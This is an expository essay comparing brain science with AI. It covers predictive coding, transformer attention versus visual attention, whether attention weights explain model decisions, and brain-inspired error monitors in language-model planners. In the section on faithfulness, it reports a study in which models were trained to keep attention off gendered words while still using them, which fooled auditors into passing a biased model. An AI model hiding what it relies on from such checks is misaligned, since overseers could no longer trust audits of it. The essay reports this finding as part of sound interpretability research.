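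Charlotte Caucheteux, Alexandre Gramfort and Jean-Rémi King tested for longer-range prediction in 2023, using brain scans of 304 people listening to stories. GPT-2's representations of the words so far predicted the scans fairly well. Adding representations of upcoming words improved the fit, most of all for words about eight ahead. Frontal and parietal areas seemed to predict further ahead than areas more directly involved in hearing. The researchers called this a "predictive coding hierarchy" in their title, but they measured no error signals passing between areas, so the study provides evidence about prediction, which is a much broader idea than predictive coding.

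Earlier work had found that models that are better at predicting words also match brain recordings better. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, by Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth, offered an alternative explanation for this match. They compared representations from networks trained on many language tasks, and found that other abilities also tracked the match to the brain, at least one of them more closely than word prediction. Within a language model, the layers most useful for predicting the next word matched the brain less well than some earlier layers. Antonello and Huth concluded that language models fit brain data because predicting text requires them to learn many general features of language, which a brain would need to understand speech whether or not it predicts words.

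This explanation fits the comparisons between models better than a shared goal of prediction does, but it doesn't directly explain the brain activity Goldstein found before each word. A simple possible explanation for that activity is that neighbouring words are related, so the representation of a coming word also carries information about the words just heard. In 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same supposed signs of prediction in the sound of the speech and in simple representations of the earlier words, neither of which can predict anything. People may still predict words, as many experiments on reading times suggest, but the match between GPT-2 and brain recordings is weak evidence that they do.

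### The unification that wasn't

In a 2021 post about the 2020 paper, the writer lsusr announced on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that predictive coding "has been unified with backpropagation". *Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation* recommended the post to readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and quoted lsusr's claim that the paper "permanently fuses artificial intelligence and neuroscience into a single mathematical field". The blog's author was less excited, but took the research as some evidence that artificial and natural intelligence were more alike than people had thought.

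Some readers on LessWrong drew conclusions about the future of AI. One, who had been wondering why people learn from far less data than neural networks do, thought the result ruled out the brain having a better learning algorithm. That would leave explanations such as size and prior experience, which engineers might match with larger networks and broader training. Another thought the result was a worrying sign that powerful AI could arrive sooner, because researchers had now connected the best model of the brain to the fastest-growing part of computing.

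Both inferences depend on two claims: that the brain uses predictive coding, and that predictive coding is equivalent to backpropagation. Each claim has some support, but the term "predictive coding" means something different in each case. The evidence from neuroscience concerns responses to unexpected events and feedback between brain areas. The equivalence to backpropagation applies to an algorithm that holds its predictions fixed, and no experiment suggests that the cortex does this.

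Several commenters saw parts of this problem. One pointed out that the fixed predictions imply different wiring from that in the post's diagram. Another suggested that the title should have described a proposed unification of one particular formalisation. The paper's network needed about a hundred times as much computation as backpropagation, and one reader inferred that simulating a brain would take much less computing power than estimates based on its neurons. Someone replied that the brain might be doing something more efficient, and that needing so much computation made it less likely that the brain uses this method. One commenter estimated that the language model GPT-3 had trained on ten million times as much data as a ten-year-old has experienced, which fits poorly with the idea that people learn in the same way.

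In a correction posted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Millidge wrote that predictive coding has its own problem with matching weights. It also seems to require one error neuron for every prediction neuron, which is more precise wiring than a brain is likely to have. Millidge also thought that a brain capable of backpropagation might use it as one part of a more powerful learning algorithm. If so, forecasters couldn't use even a sound proof that predictive coding is equivalent to backpropagation to work out how much data or computing power human-level AI needs.

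By 2023 Millidge had left predictive coding to work on AI alignment, expecting larger networks, simple objectives and backpropagation to produce human-level AI without further help from neuroscience. On that view, forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon depend on how quickly AI systems are improving, and would hold even if the brain learns in a completely different way.

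## Attention

The transformer, the design behind almost all current large language models, uses an operation called attention to bring context into its representation of each word. Researchers developed the operation to fix a problem in machine translation, and gave it a psychological name only after it worked.

### A late addition

In 2014 a neural translation system usually consisted of two recurrent networks. The first compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the second generated the translation from that list. These systems translated long sentences poorly because the list was the same length for forty words as for five.

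In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) gave the network that writes the translation access to the whole source sentence before each word. A small network scores how relevant each source position is to the next word. The model converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average what the network that reads the source sentence computed at each position. The writing network receives this average. In English-to-French translation, this method raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. Quality no longer fell even for sentences of 50 words or more.

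"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" calls its system RNNsearch and mostly describes the new operation as a soft search or a soft alignment. Alignment was already the term in machine translation for matching source words to target words. The word "attention" appears in only one passage, in the description of the decoder, which says that the weighting "implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder". Dzmitry Bahdanau, the first author, later recalled in a message quoted by the newsletter Turing Post that his co-author Yoshua Bengio had added the word to the conclusion in one of the final passes. His memory may be slightly off, since the word does not appear in the paper's conclusion.

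Bahdanau traced attention to translation exercises at school, where the eyes move back and forth between two texts, and said that earlier cognitive science papers had not influenced the idea. Bengio mentioned earlier computer vision systems that processed one part of an image at a time, and the way human translators concentrate on a few words at a time. Both comparisons with human translation are everyday observations, and their paper cites no neuroscience or psychology.

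Three years later Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and built the transformer around attention. They cite no neuroscience or psychology among their 40 references and never mention brains. But Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, list the paper among those explicitly motivated by human visual attention. That description is true of another paper on their list, Kelvin Xu and colleagues' 2015 work on image captioning. The word "attention" seems to have led Mehrani and Tsotsos to attribute to the transformer an origin that Vaswani and colleagues don't claim.

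### The computation for three tokens

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Three learned matrices turn each list into a query, a key and a value, terms that recall looking something up in a database. Attention then computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Suppose the text so far is "Anna said she", and the matrices have produced these invented numbers:

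| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| said | (2, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| she | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 5) |

To update "she", the model multiplies its query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 leaves 2, 0 and 1. The softmax raises $e$ to each of these powers, giving 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each by their total of 11.11. The resulting weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the output is the average of the three values with those weights:

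| Token | Weight on "Anna" | Weight on "said" | Weight on "she" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | none | none | (10, 0) |
| said | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | (5, 5) |
| she | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | (7.9, 2.1) |

The empty cells come from masking. A model that writes text from left to right must not use later tokens, so it sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Without it, "Anna" would get 0.87 of the weight instead of 0.67. The effect grows with the number of entries in each key. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot products of 64-entry queries and keys have a standard deviation of 8, and the largest score would often get nearly all the weight. Small changes to the scores would then barely change the output, so training would have only small gradients for adjusting them.

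The original transformer used keys of 64 numbers and ran eight such computations, called heads, side by side in each attention layer. A version with a single head scored 0.9 BLEU points lower. Each head computes a separate weighted average for every token, and the model computes all these averages at the same time when it processes an input text.

### Selection in the brain

Psychologists have never settled on one meaning of "attention". William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is, while a recent article by Bernhard Hommel and colleagues is titled "No one knows what attention is". In *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, Lindsay (2020) covers uses ranging from general alertness to picking out a colour, and proposes that the flexible control of limited computational resources is central to all of them.

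Attention has been studied most in vision. People see fine detail only with the centre of the retina, so each eye movement directs this limited capacity to one part of the scene. People can also attend to something without looking at it. In a typical experiment, they keep their eyes on a central point while a cue indicates where a faint pattern will probably appear, and they judge the pattern less well when it appears elsewhere.

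Either a stimulus or a goal can direct attention. A single red shape among black ones draws attention through bottom-up selection. Searching for a blue X uses top-down selection, and its control signals seem to come from prefrontal areas such as the frontal eye field. According to Lindsay, attention to a place typically raises the firing of visual neurons that respond to that place by 20 to 30 per cent, with larger changes in later visual areas.

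In a 1985 experiment, Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone trained monkeys to judge a stimulus at one location and ignore a stimulus at another without moving their eyes. They recorded from cells in V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway. Both stimuli lay inside the patch of the visual field that a cell responded to, but only one was of a kind that made the cell fire strongly. The cell fired vigorously when the monkey attended to that stimulus and much less when it attended to the other, although the image on the retina was the same. Shifting attention made little difference when the ignored stimulus lay outside the cell's patch.

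Desimone and John Duncan drew on such results for their theory of biased competition. Objects in view compete to drive the same cells, and attention tips the competition towards the one that matters. In 2009 John Reynolds and David Heeger put much of this into a formula based on divisive normalisation, in which each cell's input is divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours. In a simplified form,

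$$R_i = \frac{a_i d_i}{\sigma + \sum_j a_j d_j}$$

where $d_i$ is the drive from stimulus $i$, $a_i$ is the boost from attention, and $\sigma$ is a constant. Suppose two stimuli each supply a drive of 10, $\sigma$ is 2, and a cell responds only to the first. With no attention to either, the response is 10/22, or 0.45. If attention doubles the first stimulus's drive, the response rises to 20/32, or 0.63. If attention doubles the second's, the response falls to 10/32, or 0.31. This reproduces the pattern in Moran and Desimone's V4 cells.

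The formula has competitors. Lindsay notes that models based on the chemical messenger acetylcholine can also reproduce the neural effects of attention.

### Comparing the two

| Property | Attention in the visual system | Attention in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Favouring one object leaves less processing for the others | Every token gets its own average over all the tokens available to it |
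| Source of control | Striking stimuli, and goals signalled from prefrontal areas | Queries and keys computed from the tokens themselves |
| Feedback | Later areas send signals to earlier ones | None within one pass, though a language model's output becomes part of its next input |
| Shifts over time | The focus moves from place to place | None within one pass, though each new token brings new weights |
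| Normalisation | Division by the pooled activity of competing cells | Division by the total over competing tokens |

Normalisation is the closest match. If $\sigma$ is 0 and $e^{\text{score}}$ replaces $a_j d_j$, Reynolds and Heeger's formula becomes the softmax. Adding a constant to one token's score has the same effect as an attentional boost, because it multiplies that token's term. But the brain model's formula gives the cell's response, while the transformer's gives a weight for mixing in information from elsewhere. The match also isn't specific to attention, since many neural circuits seem to divide by pooled activity, including some in the retina, and ordinary image classifiers use a softmax to turn their final scores into probabilities.

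Attention in brains and in machine learning differs most in capacity. Brains select because they can't process everything fully, whereas RNNsearch used attention to remove a bottleneck. Bengio described the weights, which add up to 1, as a "total budget of attention", but in a transformer every token has a separate budget in every head. A text of 1,000 tokens needs up to a million scores per head. Engineers work hard to reduce this large amount of computation, but the standard operation doesn't save any processing by leaving tokens out.

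RNNsearch (2014) was closer to human attention than the transformer is. It used one set of weights at a time, which moved across the source sentence as the translation advanced, and the network producing the translation controlled where they went. The grade "same function" is fair if the function is finding the relevant part of a text while translating. Floridi and Nobre's dismissal of the similarities is therefore too harsh for RNNsearch. It is more accurate for a transformer processing a text, which still uses a weighted average but has no single moving focus.

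### Grouping in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that its attention layers perform perceptual grouping rather than attention. An attention score is high when a query resembles a key, so each patch should mix mainly with patches like itself. This resembles the grouping that psychologists have long studied in people, who see similar items as belonging together.

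To test for it, they made 1,800 images with four rows of small figures, in which neighbouring rows differed in one feature such as hue, size or orientation. They ran the images through five families of vision transformer and calculated, for each channel of an attention layer's output,

$$\text{grouping index} = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average outputs for the two kinds of figure. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give an index of 0.2. In a standard model the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer, and above 0.6 for hue in the first. Nearly all layers of the other models also scored clearly above zero.

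Zero is too easy a baseline, though. An absolute difference can't be negative, so random variation alone would push the average above zero. A layer in which every patch attended only to itself would also score well without grouping anything, because red and green patches already differ when they enter it. An untrained network would have been a better baseline.

Their second experiment tested whether the layers pick out things that people notice at once. It used 2,514 artificial images, each a grid of items with one odd item, and 2,001 photographs of similar objects with one odd object. The researchers treated the average output of each attention layer as a map of what stands out, and simulated glances at its highest points in turn. On the grids, chance performance for the standard model was 6 per cent within 15 glances and 40 per cent within 100, and the final attention layers of most models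 did no better than chance. In the photographs, nearly all the layers responded more strongly to one of the ordinary objects than to the odd one.

This is good evidence that these layers don't produce a ready-made map of striking objects. However, most of the models were trained to classify photographs, a task that doesn't reward finding the odd one out. The convolutional models that did better were built to predict where people look.

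Mehrani and Tsotsos also argue that goals can't influence a network that has no feedback. This is largely true of image classifiers, but a language model receives its instructions as tokens in the text it processes, so a goal stated in the prompt can change the attention weights computed for all the tokens after it.

Queries and keys come from different matrices, so a high attention score doesn't have to mean that two patches are alike. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) analysed the product of the two matrices in many models and found a preference for similar patches in the early layers. They point out that mixing in dissimilar patches can also be useful because it supplies context.

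### Does the grouping resemble people's?

*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli et al., 2023) compared transformers with people. Participants kept their eyes on a dot in the middle of a photograph and judged whether a second dot, either near or far, lay on the same object. The study had 72 participants and 1,020 trials. People were faster when both dots were on the same object.

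The model starts at the central dot and spreads step by step to other patches, guided by the similarity between the transformer's representations of the patches. The number of steps it takes to reach the second dot is used to predict reaction time. A shorter account of the work, *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans*, illustrates the spread over 20 steps. Models built on transformers trained on unlabelled images predicted people's reaction times better than models built on convolutional networks.

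This is impressive, since nobody had trained the transformers on the task or given them object boundaries. But the transformers supplied only the similarities between patches. The researchers added the step-by-step spreading, which predicts reaction times because it unfolds over time, and they took it from a theory of human attention. The result is therefore better evidence that transformers and people share a measure of which patches belong together than that they group patches by the same process.

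*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) makes a similar claim for this type of network. It cites an experiment by Danique Jeurissen, Matthew Self and Pieter Roelfsema in which people took longer to group two points on an object when the points were further apart. The delay suggests a process that spreads through the object. Vision transformers have no obvious counterpart to this process because they compare near and distant patches in the same step.

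In 2025, Yihao Li, Konrad Kording and colleagues used a simple probe to predict, from the networks' activity for two image patches, whether the patches belonged to the same object. The probe was more than 90 per cent accurate. Removing that information made the networks perform worse, so the networks do use it, but this doesn't show that brains use it in the same way.

All these studies fit Mehrani and Tsotsos's view that vision transformers perform grouping. They fit less well with the claim in the paper's title that this is "not attention". In the theory that Adeli and colleagues tested, people group the parts of an object by spreading attention over it, so grouping and attention aren't alternatives.

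### Memory and glial cells

Even if the transformer's operation is a poor match for attention in the brain, it may match memory retrieval, which it resembles in looking up values by comparing a query with stored keys. In 2021 James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Tim Behrens showed that a transformer with a modified way of tracking position closely resembles an existing model of the hippocampus and develops units resembling place cells and grid cells. Earlier work on grid cells in trained networks gives reason for caution, because it showed that such units can depend heavily on the designers' choices.

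Leo Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Dmitry Krotov proposed in 2023 that neurons and astrocytes could carry out the attention computation together. Astrocytes are non-neuronal brain cells that wrap around large numbers of synapses. They suggested that an astrocyte adds up activity across many synapses and uses the total to scale them, which provides the division in the softmax.

Both proposals show only that biological parts could perform this computation. The division is the most distinctive part to test. If the hippocampus retrieves memories this way, adding a near-duplicate of a stored memory should weaken the original's contribution by a predictable amount. If the astrocyte proposal is right, blocking calcium signals in astrocytes should leave single memories intact but disrupt the balance between competing ones. Timing is also a problem for this proposal, because astrocytes' calcium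 signals often take seconds, while people recognise a word in a fraction of a second.

### Reading the weights as reasons

From the start, researchers used attention weights to explain what a model had done. Bahdanau and colleagues printed the weights as grids of light and dark squares, and wrote that these show which source positions "were considered more important". Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the weights as a direct indication of what a model finds most important, but warns readers to be extremely careful in drawing conclusions from them.

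If attention weights showed which inputs a model relied on, an AI safety auditor could check whether the model had based a decision on a fact it was not supposed to use by looking at the weight on that fact.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the assumption that attention weights show how important each word is to a model's output. They mainly used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, on tasks that included judging film reviews, answering questions about short texts, and finding diagnoses in hospital records. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word is deleted, and how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word. For long film reviews, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.44 with sensitivity and 0.34 with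 deletion. For one class of newsgroup posts, it was below 0.1.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one example, the network classified a review as negative with near certainty, and its largest weight was on "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for that review by a median of only 0.006. Such cases were common across the tasks. The main exception was patients whom the network classed as diabetic, probably because a few telling words in the record determined the classification.

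A likely reason is that a weight applies to a position rather than a word. A recurrent network passes information along the sentence before attention is applied, so the position of "was" may also carry information about "waste". Consistent with this, the correlations with sensitivity rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 when Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processed each word separately. The problem should be worse in deep transformers, which mix information between positions at every layer.

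### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because a different one would fit too.

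"Attention is not not Explanation" describes four tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The first gave every position the same weight. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The learned weights contributed little on that task, so swapping them could show little about whether they explain the model's predictions. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

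The second test involved retraining the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary from the starting point alone. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients less striking.

The third experiment trained a network that processes each word separately, using attention weights from elsewhere. If the original weights mark useful words, they should help the network.

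| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every task, the simple network did better with the original network's weights than with equal weights or its own. The last row comes from the fourth test, in which a second, adversarial network was trained to match the original's predictions while making its weights as different as possible. This was feasible, and on long film reviews the adversarial network classified as well as the original with clearly different weights. But the simple network usually performed poorly when given the adversarial network's weights.

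Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what people want from an explanation. A plausible explanation is one a person would accept as reasonable, while a faithful one describes what actually produced the output. Their third test shows that attention weights contain information about which words are useful for a task. Their fourth supports Jain and Wallace on faithfulness, since two networks can make the same predictions with different attention weights.

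Safety work mostly needs attention weights to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually uses. In 2020 Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained models to infer people's occupations from short biographies while putting very little attention weight on gendered words. The models still used those words, but people who saw the weights tended to conclude otherwise, so an auditor relying on attention would have passed a biased model.

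### What researchers do with attention now

Later work weakened parts of both papers. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that established methods of measuring a word's importance often disagree, especially for transformers, so a low correlation between attention and one of them is hard to interpret. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith had removed words in order of importance to see how soon a decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that combining each attention weight with the output's sensitivity to it gave a better ordering than the weight alone.

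Some applied papers still offer attention weights as explanations, but now test them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a legal case and highlights the sentences with the most weight. It then deletes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes. Most of the support for the explanation comes from this deletion test, which would be just as informative if the sentences had been chosen some other way.

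*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows how little attention weights may reveal. It studies language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. In the cases where the word was most tempting, the average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 whether the model obeyed or failed. The weight on the forbidden word was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Reading these weights as a measure of consideration would imply that the model considered the instruction equally in both cases, and would not explain the failures. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal, a term that describes where information can flow from but not what the model does with it. Researchers who trace circuits inside language models similarly use attention patterns as hints about which heads to test by ablation.

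### Did the word cause the misreading?

The name "attention" made it easier to read a chart of attention weights as a record of what the model took into account, because people who attend to something usually take it into account. A neutral name such as "mixing weights" would at least have prompted readers to ask what was being mixed.

But the earliest example suggests that the word "attention" is not the only reason people read the weights as measures of importance. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that some positions "were considered more important" while discussing what they called alignments, several pages after the only passage that mentions attention. The weights are easy to read this way because they are positive, add up to 1 and each correspond to a word. People would probably have coloured in the words and read them as reasons whatever the operation was called. Researchers could test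 this by showing people the same coloured text labelled either "attention weights" or "mixing weights" and asking which words the model relied on.

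## Error monitoring

Error monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to notice one's own mistakes. For example, a typist who hits the wrong key often reaches for the backspace before looking at the screen. In 1966 Patrick Rabbitt reported that people correct many errors very quickly even when the task gives them no feedback, so the brain must produce some error signal of its own. Engineers now use "monitor" for parts of language model systems that check a model's work. Some engineers cite the anterior cingulate cortex, the region in the frontal lobe most often linked to the brain's error signals.

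### Conflict between responses

In the early 1990s, research groups led by Michael Falkenstein and William Gehring recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people who had to press keys quickly. When someone pressed the wrong key, the voltage over the front and middle of the head dipped, reaching its lowest point within about a tenth of a second. This dip, the error-related negativity, comes too early to be a reaction to feedback. Later studies traced it mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex and nearby areas.

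In 1998, Cameron Carter and colleagues found in brain scans that the anterior cingulate cortex was active not only during errors but also during correct responses if two responses had competed. This is a problem for the view that the region detects errors by comparing the response given with the correct one. That view also leaves it unclear why a brain that already had the correct response gave the wrong one.

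Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the region detects the competition itself. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* lists the situations that led them to this view. The region is often active when people have to hold back a habitual response, when they choose between equally strong options, when errors are likely, and when things turn out badly. Botvinick's group measured conflict by multiplying the activations of the competing responses:

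$$\text{conflict} = w \, a_1 a_2$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of two responses, and $w$ is how strongly each inhibits the other. If $w$ is 1, two responses at 0.5 give a conflict of 0.25, while responses at 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09. Two weak responses at 0.1 give 0.01, so a person with no idea what to do has very little conflict in this sense.

In a common test, people see a row of arrows and press a key for the direction of the middle one. If the outer arrows point the other way, they activate the wrong response. Nick Yeung, Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen used this task in 2004 to explain the error-related negativity. A person who responds too early makes a mistake, but the brain goes on processing the middle arrow, which activates the correct response while the wrong one is still active. Invented activations show the timing:

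| Moment | Correct response | Wrong response | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trial, just before the keypress | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Correct trial, just after the keypress | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Error trial, at the keypress | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Error trial, a moment later | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

A conflict monitor therefore only has to multiply two activations, which requires neither the right answer nor the rules of the task. This avoids a problem with many older accounts of self-control, which assumed a homunculus, a little person in the head who supervises everything else and whose own intelligence then needs explaining.

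*Neural Dynamics of Cognitive Control in Various Types of Incongruence* describes a single loop that handles every kind of conflict. A monitor detects the conflict, and a control module responds, for instance by focusing attention more tightly on the middle arrow. If the theory is right, different kinds of conflict should produce similar brain activity.

### Other theories of the region

Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed in 2002 that the error-related negativity reflects a negative reward prediction error. On their account, a dip in dopamine reaches the anterior cingulate cortex when events turn out worse than expected, and the region uses it to learn which actions to choose. William Alexander and Joshua Brown argued in 2011 that the region predicts the outcomes of actions and responds when a prediction fails, whether the outcome is good or bad. A 2010 brain-scanning study by Ryan Jessup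 and colleagues supports their view. When a task was so hard that people usually failed, the region responded more to successes than to errors. We wouldn't expect this if the region only detected errors, or if Holroyd and Coles's theory were right.

Botvinick's view also changed. In 2013 Amitai Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed that the region estimates whether more mental effort would be worthwhile. In their account, conflict is one of several inputs to that estimate.

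Recordings from single neurons have made the conflict theory harder to dismiss but have also shown that it is incomplete. In 2003 Shigehiko Ito and colleagues found neurons in the monkey anterior cingulate cortex that responded to errors and to rewards, but none that signalled conflict. In humans, however, Sameer Sheth and colleagues reported in 2012 that neurons in this region fired more when a task involved more conflict. Their patients were about to have surgery that destroys a small part of the region. Before the operation, patients handled a difficult trial better when the previous trial had also been difficult, but afterwards this benefit disappeared. This is causal evidence, though from few patients.

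In 2022 Zhongzheng Fu, Ueli Rutishauser and colleagues recorded from neurons in and near the region while epilepsy patients performed two different conflict tasks. Some neurons signalled errors or conflict in both tasks, others in only one. This partly supports the idea of an all-purpose monitor, but also shows that the same tissue carries several distinct signals. "Monitors errors" is a loose summary of what the region does, and its function is still in dispute, so anyone who models software on it has to say which theory they mean.

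### The Modular Agentic Planner

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Shanka Subhra Mondal and Ida Momennejad presented a planning system for language models in *A Prefrontal Cortex-inspired Architecture for Planning in Large Language Models*. They later named it the Modular Agentic Planner. It divides planning among several modules, each a separate copy of a language model (originally OpenAI's GPT-4) with its own instructions and usually a few worked examples.

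The system works in a loop. A TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal. An Actor proposes two possible moves, and a Monitor checks them against the rules of the task. If a move breaks a rule, the Monitor returns a description of the error and the Actor tries again. A Predictor then works out the position each valid move would lead to, and the system repeats the process from those positions to look two moves ahead. An Evaluator scores the results, the system makes the most promising move, and an Orchestrator checks whether the system has reached the goal.

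One of the main tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Webb and colleagues rewrote it with numbers in three lists so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on descriptions of the puzzle from its training. Only the last number in a list may move, and only to the end of a list whose numbers are all smaller. If list A holds 0 and 1, list B holds 2, and list C is empty, moving 1 to C is valid. Moving 0 breaks the first rule because 1 comes after it, and moving 1 to B breaks the second because 2 is larger than 1.

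Checking these rules is quite different from measuring conflict. The numbers in the table below represent how strongly an Actor might favour each of two moves.

| Situation | Activations | Conflict | Correct rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two valid moves, equally attractive | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | Accepts both |
| An invalid move strongly preferred to a valid one | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | Rejects the preferred move |

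The conflict measure is higher in the harmless case than in the case where the planner is about to make a mistake. The planner's Monitor needs knowledge of the rules and the current position, which Botvinick's measure does not use. The Monitor is, in effect, a homunculus. This is reasonable in engineering, where a capable language model is available and nobody needs to explain its intelligence, but it means the planner does not test the theory.

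The grade is "name only" when the comparison is with conflict monitoring. "Same function" is defensible if error monitoring means catching bad actions in general, but that definition is broad enough to include a spelling checker.

### What the Monitor contributes

Webb and colleagues removed one part of the planner at a time and tested each version on 24 puzzles with three numbers:

| System | Puzzles solved | Invalid moves |
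|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 74% | 0% |
| Without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without tree search (looking ahead) | 32% | 0% |
| Without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-4 alone, with two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4 alone, without examples | 11% | 30% |

The ablation is convincing evidence that the Monitor prevents invalid moves. They appeared only in the version without it, and that version solved fewer puzzles than GPT-4 alone did when given two examples. Extra calls to the model don't explain the planner's advantage, because two other methods that call a model many times, multi-agent debate and tree of thoughts, solved only 25 and 6 per cent of the puzzles.

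However, Webb and colleagues didn't try replacing the Monitor with an ordinary component, such as a few lines of code that apply both rules. In an analysis of the planner's failures on this puzzle, the Monitor made no mistakes, so a correct program would have given the same verdicts and the planner should have done about equally well.

Brain damage in people also has different effects from removing the Monitor, which caused illegal moves. In 1995 Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman found that patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did badly on the Tower of Hanoi, and attributed much of this to trouble with moves that temporarily lead away from the goal. The comparison is rough because the patients' injuries were not confined to the anterior cingulate cortex, but it does not support a one-to-one match between the module and that region.

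### One planner, three descriptions

The planner's history shows how loosely a brain label can be attached to a method. After the 2023 preprint, a revision described the planner in its abstract as "modular" and "agentic". *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the journal version, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

| | 2023 preprint | Revised preprint | 2025 article |
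|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Prefrontal cortex-inspired | Modular agentic | Brain-inspired |
| Source of the design | Modules in the prefrontal cortex | Neuroscience and reinforcement learning | Processes mostly associated with particular brain regions |
| Tests named in the abstract | Graph traversal, Tower of Hanoi | The same, plus PlanBench and StrategyQA | The same four as the revision |
| What the closing sentence credits | Knowledge from cognitive neuroscience | A modular, multi-agent approach | Knowledge from cognitive neuroscience |

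The revision added harder versions of the graph task, comparisons with more methods, and tests with Llama 3 70B, a smaller model. With that model, the planner solved 50 per cent of the three-number puzzles, slightly more than GPT-4 alone. The division of labour and the results in the ablation table stayed much the same. The part that decides when to stop was called "task coordination" in the first abstract, "orchestration" in the second, and "task coordination" again in the third.

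The last sentence of the 2023 abstract credits "the benefit of utilizing knowledge from cognitive neuroscience", and the 2025 abstract repeats that sentence word for word. The revision instead credits "a modular and multi-agent approach to planning with LLMs". The experiments support the revision's sentence much better, because they compared a modular planner with less modular ones, not a design based on neuroscience with an equally modular design based on something else.

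The neuroscience sentence could be a claim about origin, meaning that reading about the brain led to a useful system. That is plausible for the Monitor, which the paper lists among its new components, but less so for tree search and subgoals, which it traces to AI research from the 1950s.

### Thought-ICS and the discrete step

A second system, Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts), draws on a supposed fact about the anterior cingulate cortex. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) introduce this self-correction method in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They say that the region monitors errors at meaningful decision points, which are larger than the firing of one neuron and smaller than a whole sequence of behaviour. They conclude from this that a language model should also reason in discrete steps, so that it can find and replace a faulty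 one.

The cited studies only weakly support the claim that the region responds more to discrete steps than to a continuous stream. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, for example, people made one keypress at a time, so any error signal had to belong to one discrete response. The experiment didn't test for that difference. In Botvinick's theory, conflict rises and falls continuously as activations change.

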